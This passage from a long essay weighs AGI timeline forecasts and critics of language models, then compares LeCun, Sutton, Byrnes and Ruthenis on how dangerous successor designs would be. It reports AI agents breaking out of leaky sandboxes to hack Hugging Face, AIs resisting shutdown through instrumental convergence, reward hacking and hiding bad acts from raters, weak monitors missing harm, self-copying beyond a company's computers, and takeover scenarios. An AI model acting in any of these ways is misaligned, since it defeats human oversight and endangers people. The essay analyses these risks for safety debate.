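Both forecasts look less bad when expressed as a range of probabilities. In 2007, the rule gave a 7% chance that the next advance would come within three years, as deep learning did. In 2011, it gave an 86% chance of an advance within six years, and the transformer came in that time. A sound method will produce results like these fairly often, but two results are far too few to show that this one works. Critics on the blog were also right that each estimate rests on a single number.

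The rule also assumes that we apply it at a random moment. But people are more likely to argue about the next breakthrough when AI is in the news, which tends to be soon after the last one. That timing makes *a* small, so they predict the next advance too early. Alexander recommended Lindy's Law only for "conditions of true ignorance", and the history of AI gives forecasters at least a little evidence.

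A few commenters found it suspicious that the predicted wait grows as time passes. But if you don't know how often something happens, a long wait should make you suspect that it is rare. With some things, such as a bus that normally comes every twenty minutes, a long wait does suggest the next one is close. The distribution has no finite average, so "nine years" can only be a median.

### From a new idea to human-level AI

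The formula estimates when the next big advance will arrive, but human-level AI might need several. Suppose that advances as big as the transformer come at a steady rate, with a 50% chance of at least one every nine years. The chance of at least one in the next ten years is then 54%, of at least two 18%, and of at least three 4%. One commenter suggested that AGI might be 20 to 100 such advances away. At this rate, twenty would take about 260 years on average.

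The possibility that more than one advance is needed seems to deserve more weight than any complaint about the statistics. Alexander called Lindy's Law "a useful upper bound" on the wait, but it can only be an upper bound if a single advance is enough. Sutton thinks there may be two key things missing, and Carmack counted about half a dozen.

Later ideas may also be harder to find than earlier ones. Alexander replied that a field usually attracts more researchers as it matures, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. He added that the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate, and that AI will soon speed up the search. Yet by his own account, they have produced nothing as revolutionary as the transformer since 2017. Most of the new researchers work on language models, so this may be weak evidence of how hard other ideas are to find.

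His point about AI's help is stronger. METR estimates that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research, and in November 2026 Claude helped Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Armstrong and Sotala had used as their example of an unpredictable insight. A system can be very useful in the search for new designs even if it can't do everything a person can. If language models stop short of human level, they may therefore still raise q.

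A new idea takes time to develop. The transformer came out in 2017 and ChatGPT in 2022. Alexander argued that companies spent most of those five years building up computing power, which they now have, so if somebody found a better approach in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly train a network the size of a human brain. A commenter replied that OpenAI's researchers had also been running experiments, often one after another, and that the work would have taken at least a couple of years even with today's computers.

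A delay like this lowers the ten-year chance but leaves it well above zero. If the next advance is as big as the transformer and takes two years to develop after it arrives, it has to arrive within eight years, and the chance falls from 53% to 47%. With a five-year delay, the chance is 36%.

Some of what companies have built may not be much use to a successor design. Commenters noted that companies are buying chips suited to the large matrix multiplications that transformers need. They also noted that language models had a huge amount of internet text to learn from, while nobody has a comparable collection of touch and movement data. Data might be less of an obstacle for LeCun's approach, since V-JEPA 2 learned mostly from internet video. Monty or a 20-watt agent might get little benefit from a data centre full of today's chips.

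Commenters also disagreed about funding. One thought language models were taking nearly all of it. Another listed four founders, including LeCun and Sutskever, who had each raised more than a billion dollars for startups outside the language model mainstream. It isn't clear that all four companies have given up on language models. If language models stopped improving, investors might also cut spending on AI in general. Alexander thought demand for existing AI would support the data centres for a while, but he agreed that a stall of several years would be bad for the economy.

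He also argued, without relying on Lindy's Law, that companies have little reason to risk a new approach while larger language models keep getting better. If those gains stopped, he expected a few months of confusion while companies tried existing alternatives, then progress at the old rate from where language models had left off. On this view, the best forecast is to extend the language model trend, even if language models themselves never reach AGI.

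That is a much bolder claim than a 25% chance in three to five years. A commenter asked why a new approach should appear just as the old one fails, since by Alexander's own dates 43 years passed between the multi-layer perceptron and deep learning. Alexander referred to an older argument that new methods tend to appear once computers are powerful enough to run them. The commenter read it and thought it was poorly supported, because researchers could have adopted backpropagation at least a decade before they did.

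One of Alexander's own examples also counts against his argument, because it shows that a series of replacement technologies can end. In his post on trends, he described how engineers kept raising the airspeed record by moving to better types of engine, until they reached about 3,500 km/h. Nobody then had enough reason to pay for the next type, and the record has stood ever since. Funding for AI is less likely to run out, since companies have far more to gain from better AI than from faster aircraft.

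### Accepting the criticism but not the dates

A reader can accept the critics' case against language models without accepting their claims about their own designs. Chollet, for example, criticizes systems that people can test today, but his date for AGI depends on research nobody has finished.

Yarrow Bouchard, the EA Forum writer who found that date extremely dubious, takes this position in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*. Bouchard expects someone to find a better approach than language models eventually, but thinks that even if this happened soon, getting from the first idea to working AGI within seven years would be extremely unlikely.

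There is a good case for a low q. Researchers had backpropagation by 1970, but the deep learning boom didn't start until AlexNet used it about forty years later. Neuroscientists have studied the brain for more than a century and still can't say how it learns. LeCun published his plan in 2022 and forecast in 2024 that reaching human-level AI would take at least another decade, which is at least twelve years after he published the plan.

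Recent short timelines also rely heavily on the success of language models. Someone who considers that success irrelevant to AGI should go back to something like the forecasts people made before ChatGPT. In the 2022 survey by Stein-Perlman and colleagues, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. A doubter who starts from that forecast, and thinks other researchers were already too impressed by language models, can expect AGI late in the century without contradiction.

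But this person has to defend a low q directly. A q of 5% for 2036 is defensible if, for example, there is a 50% chance that somebody finds the right idea by the early 2030s and a 10% chance that it then leads to human-level AI in time. A similar q follows if AI needs three more advances as big as the transformer, which had a 4% chance of arriving within ten years on the assumptions above. In either case, the person should be able to explain why today's computing power, money and AI research assistants wouldn't speed up progress much more than that.

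Bouchard's own figure is much harder to defend. In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, published a few weeks after the first post, Bouchard (2025) again put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000. The total can't be that low unless p and q are both below 0.1%. If there is a 20% chance that the right idea already exists in some little-known paper, the chance of developing it by 2032 would have to be below 0.5%. If the first chance is 50%, the second would have to be below 0.2%.

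Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, challenged Bouchard on this point. Byrnes also doubts that language models will become AGI. But he noted that in 2018 they were the subject of a few papers, and that seven years later they could pass almost any written exam. In 2018, a forecast of that would have sounded absurd. He also thought the right approach might have been under development for ten years without doing anything impressive enough to attract attention. He said he would not have argued with a probability below 20% for getting from an obscure idea to AGI in seven years, but he saw no way to justify one below 0.1%.

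Bouchard answered that language models still weren't AGI after those seven years, so they hardly show that seven years is enough. That is a good reply to anyone who treats the example as proof, but it is much weaker as support for extreme confidence. Bouchard conceded that the judgement came from an intuition about how fast AI progresses. Examples that range from seven years to forty suggest a wide spread of dates, with more than a one in a thousand chance for the early ones.

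People who have thought about q for years still find it hard to estimate. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a participant said that his median for superintelligence was decades away after talking to some colleagues and less than ten years away after talking to others. He had recently moved towards earlier dates, partly because he took OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, as a sign that leading companies could still innovate when their existing methods began to bring smaller gains.

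### What the doubt is worth

If the critics are right about language models, the biggest effect is to make human-level AI less likely in the next few years. Researchers would have to find, develop and scale up a successor design, so q is small for any near date, and nearly all the chance of very early human-level AI comes from p.

Suppose the believer gives language models a 30% chance of reaching human-level AI by the end of 2028, and other designs a 1% chance if they don't. Cutting the language models' chance to 1% lowers the total from about 31% to about 2%, a drop of more than nine-tenths. For 2036, cutting it to 2% lowered the total by only about two-thirds, because the other designs had more time. A doubter therefore has good reason to reject a forecast such as the 65% that Legg gave in November 2026 for "Minimal AGI" before 2028, but can't reject one for the late 2030s on the same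 grounds.

Doubt about language models may tell us little about how much later superintelligence will arrive. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, apparently Byrnes, thought that language models won't reach superintelligence but still expected it in 5 to 25 years, and added that it could well fall outside that range.

Byrnes also objects to treating uncertainty as a reason to wait. When someone told him there was no guarantee that AI progress would continue, he agreed but said certainty was the wrong threshold, because people prepare for many dangers that may never happen. By that standard, even the 7% for the critic without a design could justify some preparation. The amount justified depends on how much money and effort preparing would take and on how dangerous the successor design would be.

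If human-level AI needs a new approach, people may also get a warning that they wouldn't get if language models could reach it. They might see language models stall, companies move their researchers, and a different kind of system start to improve. Governments and safety researchers could treat those changes as a signal.

A new approach might come with little warning. Alexander's period of confusion would last only a few months, and companies might spend it getting more out of their existing models, so that outsiders noticed nothing. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) discusses a more extreme possibility, in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. Beforehand, the new approach would look like one unimpressive project among many.

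One objection is that somebody would have found such a powerful approach by now if it existed. Byrnes concedes in *Foom & Doom 1* that technologies with a lot of money at stake rarely make sudden leaps that people could have made years earlier. His counterexamples include the "torpedo" baseball bat, a simple change of shape that players took up only in 2025. The bat is a weak comparison for AI because many well-funded teams are searching for better AI, so a sudden leap from obscurity is probably less likely than a few years of visible improvement.

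But the improvement might not look like a change of approach. A company could add a world model to its chatbot one year and continual learning the next, and keep selling it under the same name. LeCun expects language to remain as an interface, and Marcus already counts Claude Code as neurosymbolic. Anyone who plans to start worrying when language models are replaced might miss the change unless they decide in advance what would count as one.

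## How dangerous the critics think their own designs would be

LeCun thinks people will stay in control of human-level AI. Sutton thinks they will lose some of that control and should accept it. Neither argues that the danger is low because human-level AI is far off. Some other critics of language models expect the next kind of AI to be much more dangerous. Their predicted dates all overlap, so they disagree about the danger because of other premises. A reader can judge those premises without first deciding when human-level AI will arrive.

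### LeCun's case for control by design

In October 2026, Fortune published an interview with LeCun under the headline *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). LeCun did say that the prospect of AI killing everyone doesn't worry him, but he used the words "zero concerns" in a separate remark about recent cases of AI agents going rogue. In one such case, in July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

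LeCun calls the incidents "totally preventable". He says the agents did exactly what people had asked, and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". He blames much of the alarm about AI on effective altruism and calls Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded". Even if he is right about why people worry, that isn't evidence about whether the danger is real.

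A better sandbox would probably have stopped the agents. But if doing only what people had asked led them to break into another company's systems, then the request left out something people cared about. This matters for LeCun's own design, which depends on people giving the system the right objectives.

He calls the design objective-driven AI. In a LinkedIn post covered by The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he proposed wiring AI systems so that they can act only to achieve specific goals, within strict guardrails. The system picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost, which includes a penalty for breaking guardrails. In simplified form:

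cost of a plan = cost of missing the goal + w × cost of breaking the guardrails

Suppose a robot is carrying a knife across a kitchen. The direct route takes 5 seconds but passes close to a child, which breaks a guardrail and scores 1. The longer route takes 20 seconds and scores 0. The robot picks the route with the lowest total, which is the time in seconds plus the guardrail score multiplied by a weight w. If w is 100, the direct route totals 105 and the longer one 20, so the robot takes the longer one. If w is 10, the direct route totals 15, so the robot walks past the child. Engineers could avoid choosing a weight by making the system reject every plan that breaks a guardrail, but it would still have to recognize which plans do.

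In LeCun's design, the guardrails apply every time the system plans. A language model has no separate place for such rules. Its developers train it to behave well and hope the training carries over to new situations. According to *Steering the future of AI*, Digital Watch's summary of a conference session, LeCun believes his approach will make AI safe by construction. The summary also reports that he compares the risk to that of air travel, a risk that careful engineering and regulation have made small.

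### What to write in the cost module

The main objection is that nobody knows how to write the objectives. Byrnes made it in detail in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), a post about LeCun's 2022 position paper. In the paper, LeCun puts the system's basic drives in a hard-wired module that nothing can change later. He suggests drives such as hunger, pain, curiosity, pleasure in human company and discomfort at human pain.

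Byrnes thinks some of these drives would work against human control. A robot that wants a full battery, and suspects that people might not recharge it, has a reason to make sure it never needs their help. Removing hunger wouldn't solve the problem, because almost any goal, even designing a better solar cell, gives a system reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence. Curiosity would be hard to remove, since the system may need it to learn.

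The friendly drives are supposed to outweigh this, but LeCun describes them in a few phrases, so Byrnes tried to work out how somebody would program them. People could watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on whether anyone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. Engineers would train a network to predict the ratings, freeze it and put it in the cost module. A robot could then earn a high score by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin, provided they kept thanking it.

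None of the people rating the video would have seen a scene like that, so the network would be scoring it by guesswork. The network's mistakes are especially dangerous because the planner searches for the plans with the best scores, so it will tend to find ones that are wrongly scored well. A second network in LeCun's design, the critic, learns to predict future costs and could be wrong about unfamiliar plans in the same way.

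One commenter pointed out that the cost module would probably receive the world model's abstract descriptions instead of raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might reduce some of the mistakes. But people would then have to label descriptions they can't read, and the descriptions would change as the world model learned, while the module receiving them stayed fixed. Another commenter suggested letting the world model change only a little over any five-year period, which seems a serious drawback for a system meant to learn quickly. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a post that grew out of the same discussion, proposes other changes to the design.

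Relying on the world model's descriptions is already a practical problem. The H-JEPA network at first left the robot's arm out of its descriptions, so it could not have supported a guardrail against hitting people with the arm. Zhang and colleagues could spot that fault because planning failed, but a guardrail could fail without affecting the task, and engineers might not notice until somebody got hurt.

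LeCun proposes building in many guardrails. The broadest are empathy and subservience to humans. Below them would be simple rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. The Decoder reports that he compares the guardrails to instincts, like the one evolution hard-wired into parents to care for their young. He has said that making AI safe will be easier than many people claim, but that all such talk is speculation until somebody has a design for human-level AI. He also argues that intelligence doesn't make something want to dominate others.

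That last point is correct, but the robot with the battery has no desire to dominate anyone and seeks control only to stay charged. Human kindness shows that a brain can have the kind of drive LeCun wants, as Byrnes himself often argues. But scientists don't know how the brain produces that drive, so they can't yet copy it into a cost module.

The comparison with aircraft depends on how bad the early failures are. Engineers made flying safer partly by investigating crashes, and no crash threatened everyone. The comparison also depends on the builders being careful, but LeCun told Fortune that many AI labs don't understand cybersecurity. His low estimate of risk therefore requires future developers to be much better at safety than he thinks today's are.

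One could defend LeCun's 2022 paper as an early sketch that treated every part of the design briefly. Byrnes replies that if somebody proposed genetically engineering a new intelligent species, nobody would accept "make it care about humans" as a detail to work out later. He would stop the rest of the research until that problem was solved.

### Sutton's case for sharing power

Sutton ends the slides that contain his 2015 forecast with a section on sharing power, which he calls the hard problem. He doesn't claim that people will stay in control. He begins with "the enslavement problem", which is how to avoid making AIs into slaves and ourselves into slave masters. He defines a slave as someone who works for another against their will and would stop if not coerced. He thinks slavery is morally wrong and also fails in the long run: "If we make super-intelligent slaves, then we will have super-intelligent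 adversaries."

Sutton's alternative is to accept that some AIs will be outside our control. They would compete and cooperate with us as other people do, but differ from us and from each other much more than people do. Society would need social, legal, political and cultural arrangements for this to go well. Sutton expects ordinary humans to become less important, and advises them to lose their "sense of entitlement" and include AIs in their "circle of empathy".

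Sutton still held similar views in February 2026. In *The future of AI*, a talk at a mathematics institute at UCLA, he argued that the politics of AI parallels the politics of people, and that in both we should avoid centralized control based on fear or safety and look for decentralized cooperation (Sutton, 2026). He presented AI as the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and thought people should embrace it with courage and pride.

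LeCun predicts that humans will keep control, while Sutton judges that losing some of it would be acceptable. Only LeCun is claiming that the risk is low in the usual sense. Someone could agree with everything in Sutton's slides and still put the chance of humans losing control at 90%, and someone who puts human interests first should find the slides alarming. News reports that list both men as unworried about AI obscure this difference.

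The parts of Sutton's argument can be judged separately. He makes a political prediction that nobody can stop powerful AI, which could be wrong if only a few companies or countries could build it. His claim that control creates adversaries depends on the AI wanting something different from what people ask of it. LeCun hopes to build a system whose only motives are the ones people give it. By Sutton's definition, that system wouldn't be a slave, since nobody would have to coerce it. Byrnes asks whether engineers can build such a system when he discusses the cost module.

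The part about cooperation seems the weakest. People with conflicting interests often cooperate because each can hurt the others or stop trading with them. In his slides, Sutton predicts beings "inevitably much more powerful than our current selves". If the gap in power were large enough, they might have no practical reason to keep an agreement with us, and would keep it only if they wanted to. Laws and customs that people set up while they still had the advantage might help for a time, but Sutton doesn't explain what would enforce them once people lost that advantage.

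### Why Byrnes expects something worse than a language model

Byrnes agrees with LeCun and Sutton that language models won't reach human-level AI. He thinks the AI that does will probably be "brain-like", by which he means that it will use the same learning methods that let humans invent technology and carry out large projects. In June 2025 he guessed that superintelligence was 5 to 25 years away, or between 2030 and 2050. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, describes people who put the chance of catastrophe below 50% as over-optimistic. His argument goes roughly as follows:

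1. Language models learn mostly by copying people, so they pick up human kindness along with human abilities.
2. A brain-like AI wouldn't learn by copying, so it wouldn't pick up kindness that way.
3. Everything it wanted would come from a reward function that programmers write, and nobody knows how to write one that makes an AI care about people.
4. It would keep learning while in use, so a system that passed its safety tests could change afterwards.
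5. It would become very powerful soon after it became useful, leaving little time to correct mistakes.

The argument about copying is that a language model gets most of its abilities by imitating people. When it learns that people write a certain word in a certain context, it starts writing that word there itself. Byrnes illustrates how much this contributes with invented odds that a model will find a difficult proof: 1 in 10⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after learning from text, 1% after training on human feedback, and 30% after practice on problems with checkable answers. Learning from text accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten of improvement in the model's chances. So he thinks the later training mostly selects among behaviours the model has already picked up from people, which tend to include ordinary decency.

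People don't learn from each other in this way. If you see Ahmed queue for ice cream, you learn that queuing leads to ice cream, but you will join the queue only if you want some. Most people also want, to some extent, to fit in or be kind, and Byrnes thinks those feelings come from innate drives. A system without such drives could understand perfectly what Ahmed wanted and treat it only as useful information. It might still behave nicely whenever that served its goals.

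The reward function would have to provide the missing drives, and reward functions often have loopholes. One program learned to pause a game of Tetris forever so that it would never lose. If the reward comes from human ratings of the AI's behaviour, an AI that avoids getting caught doing bad things scores as well as one that avoids doing them. Language models have similar problems, but developers limit how far feedback can push them from what they learned from text. If the push is too strong, the model may just repeat a word like "bean", which is harmless. A brain-like AI would get all its abilities from rewards, so a badly chosen reward could produce a very capable system with strange goals.

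Continual learning makes testing harder. Suppose an AI has spent six months building a company. A weaker AI assigned to check 0.1% of its decisions wouldn't understand them unless it had learned the same things, and learning them might change the weaker AI's goals too. Further rewards would correct many of the stronger AI's mistakes, but a penalty would come too late for actions that can't be undone, such as copying itself to computers outside the company.

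In his companion essay, *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes says he thinks the new approach will need so little computing power that one gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level system. Once the approach does something impressive, he expects superintelligence to follow within two years, after at most about 30 person-years of further research. This argument about speed is the least certain part of his case, but even if superintelligence took twenty years to arrive, programmers would still need a good reward function.

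Byrnes's argument applies especially well to OaK, which learns from reward and never stops learning. LeCun dislikes reinforcement learning, but Byrnes counts LeCun's 2022 design as reinforcement learning because it plans actions to reduce a built-in cost. Byrnes doesn't think building human-level AI from language models is the answer either. If that is possible, he expects it to require much more learning from reward and some form of continual learning, which would remove the features that make today's models fairly safe.

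He isn't completely pessimistic. Programmers will choose the reward function directly, whereas evolution could shape human goals only indirectly, through the genes that build the brain. He guesses that the human brain's instructions for compassion and following norms amount to a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code, and he is trying to find out what they are.

### Objections in the comments

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied that the new approach would arrive more gradually. He expects developers to combine it with language models and to have weaker versions before one that reaches human level. He wrote in a comment on *Foom & Doom 2* that methods such as training on human feedback and studying a network's internal workings should carry over. If he is right, researchers could practise on systems too weak to do much harm. But he agreed that one kind of AI could be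 much harder to make safe than the other.

They also disagreed about copying. Greenblatt sees no reason developers couldn't train a brain-like AI on far more human data than any person gets. Byrnes answered that copying would get in the way of understanding, since it is better to ask what someone means than to repeat words you don't understand. Greenblatt's position seems stronger, because a company would try combining copying with a brain-like design if that made an early version more useful. But the combination would keep the kindness only if copying continued to shape what the AI wants, and not just what it knows.

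Byrnes cited the game-playing program AlphaZero to support his view that superintelligence would come soon after human-level ability. He said that getting it to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that took little more. Greenblatt estimated that this second stage takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power. For an AI that already needed a large data centre, that could mean years of building.

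Byrnes is hopeful partly because he thinks a superintelligence could care about how it acts as well as about results. Another commenter objected that an AI that merely dislikes committing murder itself might build a successor without that dislike, while an AI that wants people to live would want its successor to share that goal. Byrnes suggested that an AI could want people to remain in power at every moment, a goal it would have reason to pass on. He offered this only as an illustration, and it doesn't solve the problem of how to write such a goal in code.

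### Ruthenis's darker forecast

In early 2025 Thane Ruthenis, who also writes about AI safety, expected language models to become useful tools but never to work independently on long, unfamiliar projects. He thought somebody would find the missing ideas between roughly 2030 and 2040, and that by default everyone would die less than a year later.

Several readers found Ruthenis's view of language models plausible, but one called his prediction of extinction within a year extremely overconfident. Another pointed out that it requires AI to improve as much in that year as in all the years before it. Past advances came in smaller steps. In one public contest, for example, programmers combined 21 separate improvements to make the training of a small language model 15 times faster. Ruthenis replied that inventions can also be sudden, since nobody arrived at the aeroplane by gradually improving carriages.

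His doubts about language models have become a less reliable guide since then. He allowed that the consequences could be unpredictable if AI solved mathematics, and in November 2026 Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. The proof doesn't refute his view of long projects, because a computer can check a proof but not most other work. It also doesn't affect his prediction of extinction, which depends on how fast and how safely people could develop the next approach.

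The table compares the four views. Byrnes's dates are for superintelligence and the others are for human-level AI or something close to it.

| Person | Expected date | Expected danger | Premise behind the view of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | About 2035 or later | Very low | Engineers can write objectives and guardrails that work |
| Sutton | 50% chance by 2040 | Humans lose some control, which he accepts | Controlling AI creates adversaries, and sharing power can work out well |
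| Byrnes | 2030–2050 | High, including extinction | Nobody knows how to write a reward function that makes AI care about people |
| Ruthenis | 2030–2040 | Extinction within a year by default | The new approach becomes overwhelmingly powerful before anyone makes it safe |
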